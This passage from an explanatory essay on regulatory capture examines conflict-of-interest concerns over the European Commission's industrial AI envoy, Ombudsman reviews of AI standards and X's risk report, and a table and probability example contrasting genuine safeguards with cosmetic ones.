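Recusal means staying out of a particular decision because of a conflict of interest, while divestment means selling the shares that cause the conflict. Divestment removes the chance to profit, but recusal leaves the interest in place and works only if the person's job can be separated from it. A dispute over the Commission's adviser on industrial AI centres on whether that separation is possible.

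In early June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the supervisory board of the German industrial company Siemens, as its first special envoy for industrial AI. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he will advise on data centres, chips, language models and industrial uses of AI, and on how innovation fits with EU law. He will also write a report with recommendations.

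Four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke Snabe's appointment as AI envoy, arguing that the risk of a conflict "cannot be mitigated" (The Good Lobby, 2026, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*). They also objected to Snabe's board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and at the investment fund Temasek (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). A Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner alleged that Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. Forty-one members of the European Parliament asked what recusals would apply (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

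The Commission answered that it had checked for conflicts of interest beforehand and did not consider the Siemens role a conflict. The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027, and Snabe agreed to suspend his roles at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an AI software company. The Commission also said that its own staff did not have his expertise to the same extent. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that a spokesperson gave no details when journalists asked about the risks.

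Much depends on how thorough the conflict-of-interest check was. Under the procedure the European Ombudsman described in 2017, a prospective adviser signs a declaration that they have no conflict and lists their outside activities. The appointing commissioner, or their head of cabinet, also signs an assurance that there is no conflict. The personnel department then checks these documents and can ask for more. Both signatories want the appointment to go ahead, so the check is weak unless somebody looks beyond what they submit.

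Recusal would also be difficult, because an envoy who advises on all industrial AI could hardly avoid every subject that affects Siemens or a company that powers data centres. Suspending a board seat is a weaker safeguard than giving it up, because the adviser may expect to return. If the Commission mainly needs Snabe's knowledge, it could question him in recorded sessions and ask someone without these interests to write the recommendations. It would still get most of his information this way, though it would lose some of his judgement.

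The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026. At first it only asked the Commission to answer the groups' June letter, as MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026) reports. By November it was examining whether the Commission had followed its conflict-of-interest rules, the subject of the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The conflict of interest remains an allegation, and nobody has shown that Snabe gave biased advice, so the case concerns an appearance of undue influence and the Commission's failure to explain itself.

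### What outside review can do

An outside reviewer can check a confidential process without exposing trade secrets by reading documents that officials won't publish. The Ombudsman did this after Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 that the Commission was letting the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards for high-risk AI systems behind closed doors, in a committee dominated by a few large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have the committee's minutes made public and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients.

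The European Commission replied that the standards bodies are private organisations and that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It argued that drafts are not part of EU law and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the bodies' commercial interests. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure is hard to interpret because a consultant who works for technology companies might answer "independent". Outsiders can't check, since consultants don't have to reveal their clients.

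After a complaint about secrecy and unequal representation, the European Ombudsman inspected documents from the Commission and the standards bodies, and on 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) accepts that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. It also suggests ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The outcome doesn't establish that any standard was biased. It gives outsiders some assurance about the Commission's oversight, but they still can't see which companies the experts work for.

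The third case was about secrecy alone. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the social media company X to assess the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content. In September 2023 a journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk report. The Commission refused, and later argued that it could presume, without examining the report line by line, that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation of X. The journalist complained to the Ombudsman a year after first asking.

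X published a redacted version while the inquiry was under way. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the report itself, including the parts X had blacked out, and release as much as possible. The Commission refused again, arguing that it couldn't judge what was commercially sensitive and that wanting to scrutinise a platform's compliance was a private interest. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) rejected both arguments and confirmed a finding of maladministration. It came in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the journalist's request, and did not make the Commission release anything.

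The Commission had also warned that disclosure would undermine its dialogue with platforms. The Ombudsman thought this unlikely because platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't. This argument is less convincing for information that AI companies volunteer. The Ombudsman also relied on the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms publish their risk reports, so the reasoning may not apply fully to documents providers send to the AI Office.

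MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding. EU institutions still followed 89% of the Ombudsman's proposals and 78% of the suggestions, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). Those percentages combine easy and difficult requests, and institutions may refuse mostly where disclosure would embarrass them. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry into AI energy data by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's aims, and has not published a decision on the complaint about consultancies that worked on the Code.

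Review can still lead to stronger safeguards. The European Ombudsman records that, after an inquiry into experts for the EU's defence fund, the Commission agreed to ask candidates about shares in defence companies and family ties to the industry, and to assess their answers early in the selection. But such changes may not extend to other appointments. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with conflict-of-interest concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. Eleven years later, the appointment of Snabe raised similar questions.

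### Reassurance that hides capture

Almost any of these remedies can either remove a cause of bias or just make a process look better, depending on the details.

| Remedy | Removes a cause of bias if | Only improves the look if |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing meetings | Others can read the requests and answer them before the text changes | The register gives names and dates but not requests |
| Written reasons | Officials have to deal with the best opposing argument | Officials choose a respectable reason afterwards |
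| Equal sessions | Every group meets the drafters while they are still deciding | Some groups meet them after the decision |
| Balanced committee | Members without industry ties have the time and knowledge to object | Officials count seats and ignore who does the work |
| Recusal or divestment | The person sells the shares or has no part in the decision | The person pauses one role and keeps a similar one |
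| Funding | Poorer groups can afford their own experts | Grants pay for attendance but not for preparation |
| Outside review | The reviewer sees the evidence and officials act on the findings | Officials announce the review and ignore the result |

A captured regulator can use the weaker versions to protect itself. It can invite consumer groups to a hearing, publish a photograph of the full room, and then adopt the text it had already agreed with the largest companies. Journalists then have less reason to investigate, and the groups that attended may find it harder to complain, which is much the same effect Olney hoped the railway commission would have.

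The earlier worked example shows how this could mislead a careful group. After two closed meetings, the group put the probability that the regulator favoured large firms at 0.69, or odds of 2.25. Suppose the regulator now creates a balanced advisory committee. If 90% of neutral regulators and 90% of favouring ones would do the same, the committee is not evidence either way, and the odds should stay at 2.25. But the group might assume that only 30% of favouring regulators would create one. It would then cut the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43, and decide to comment because the expected benefit appeared to be 12.3, more than the 12 it would spend. The real expected benefit would still be 7.5.

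Now suppose the regulator instead publishes every request to change the text before acting on it. If 90% of neutral regulators would do this but only 30% of those that favour some parties would, because publication would expose the favours, the same drop in suspicion would be justified. An honest regulator therefore gains most from measures that a captured one would find hard to copy. Officials often like these measures least, because the measures also expose ordinary mistakes.
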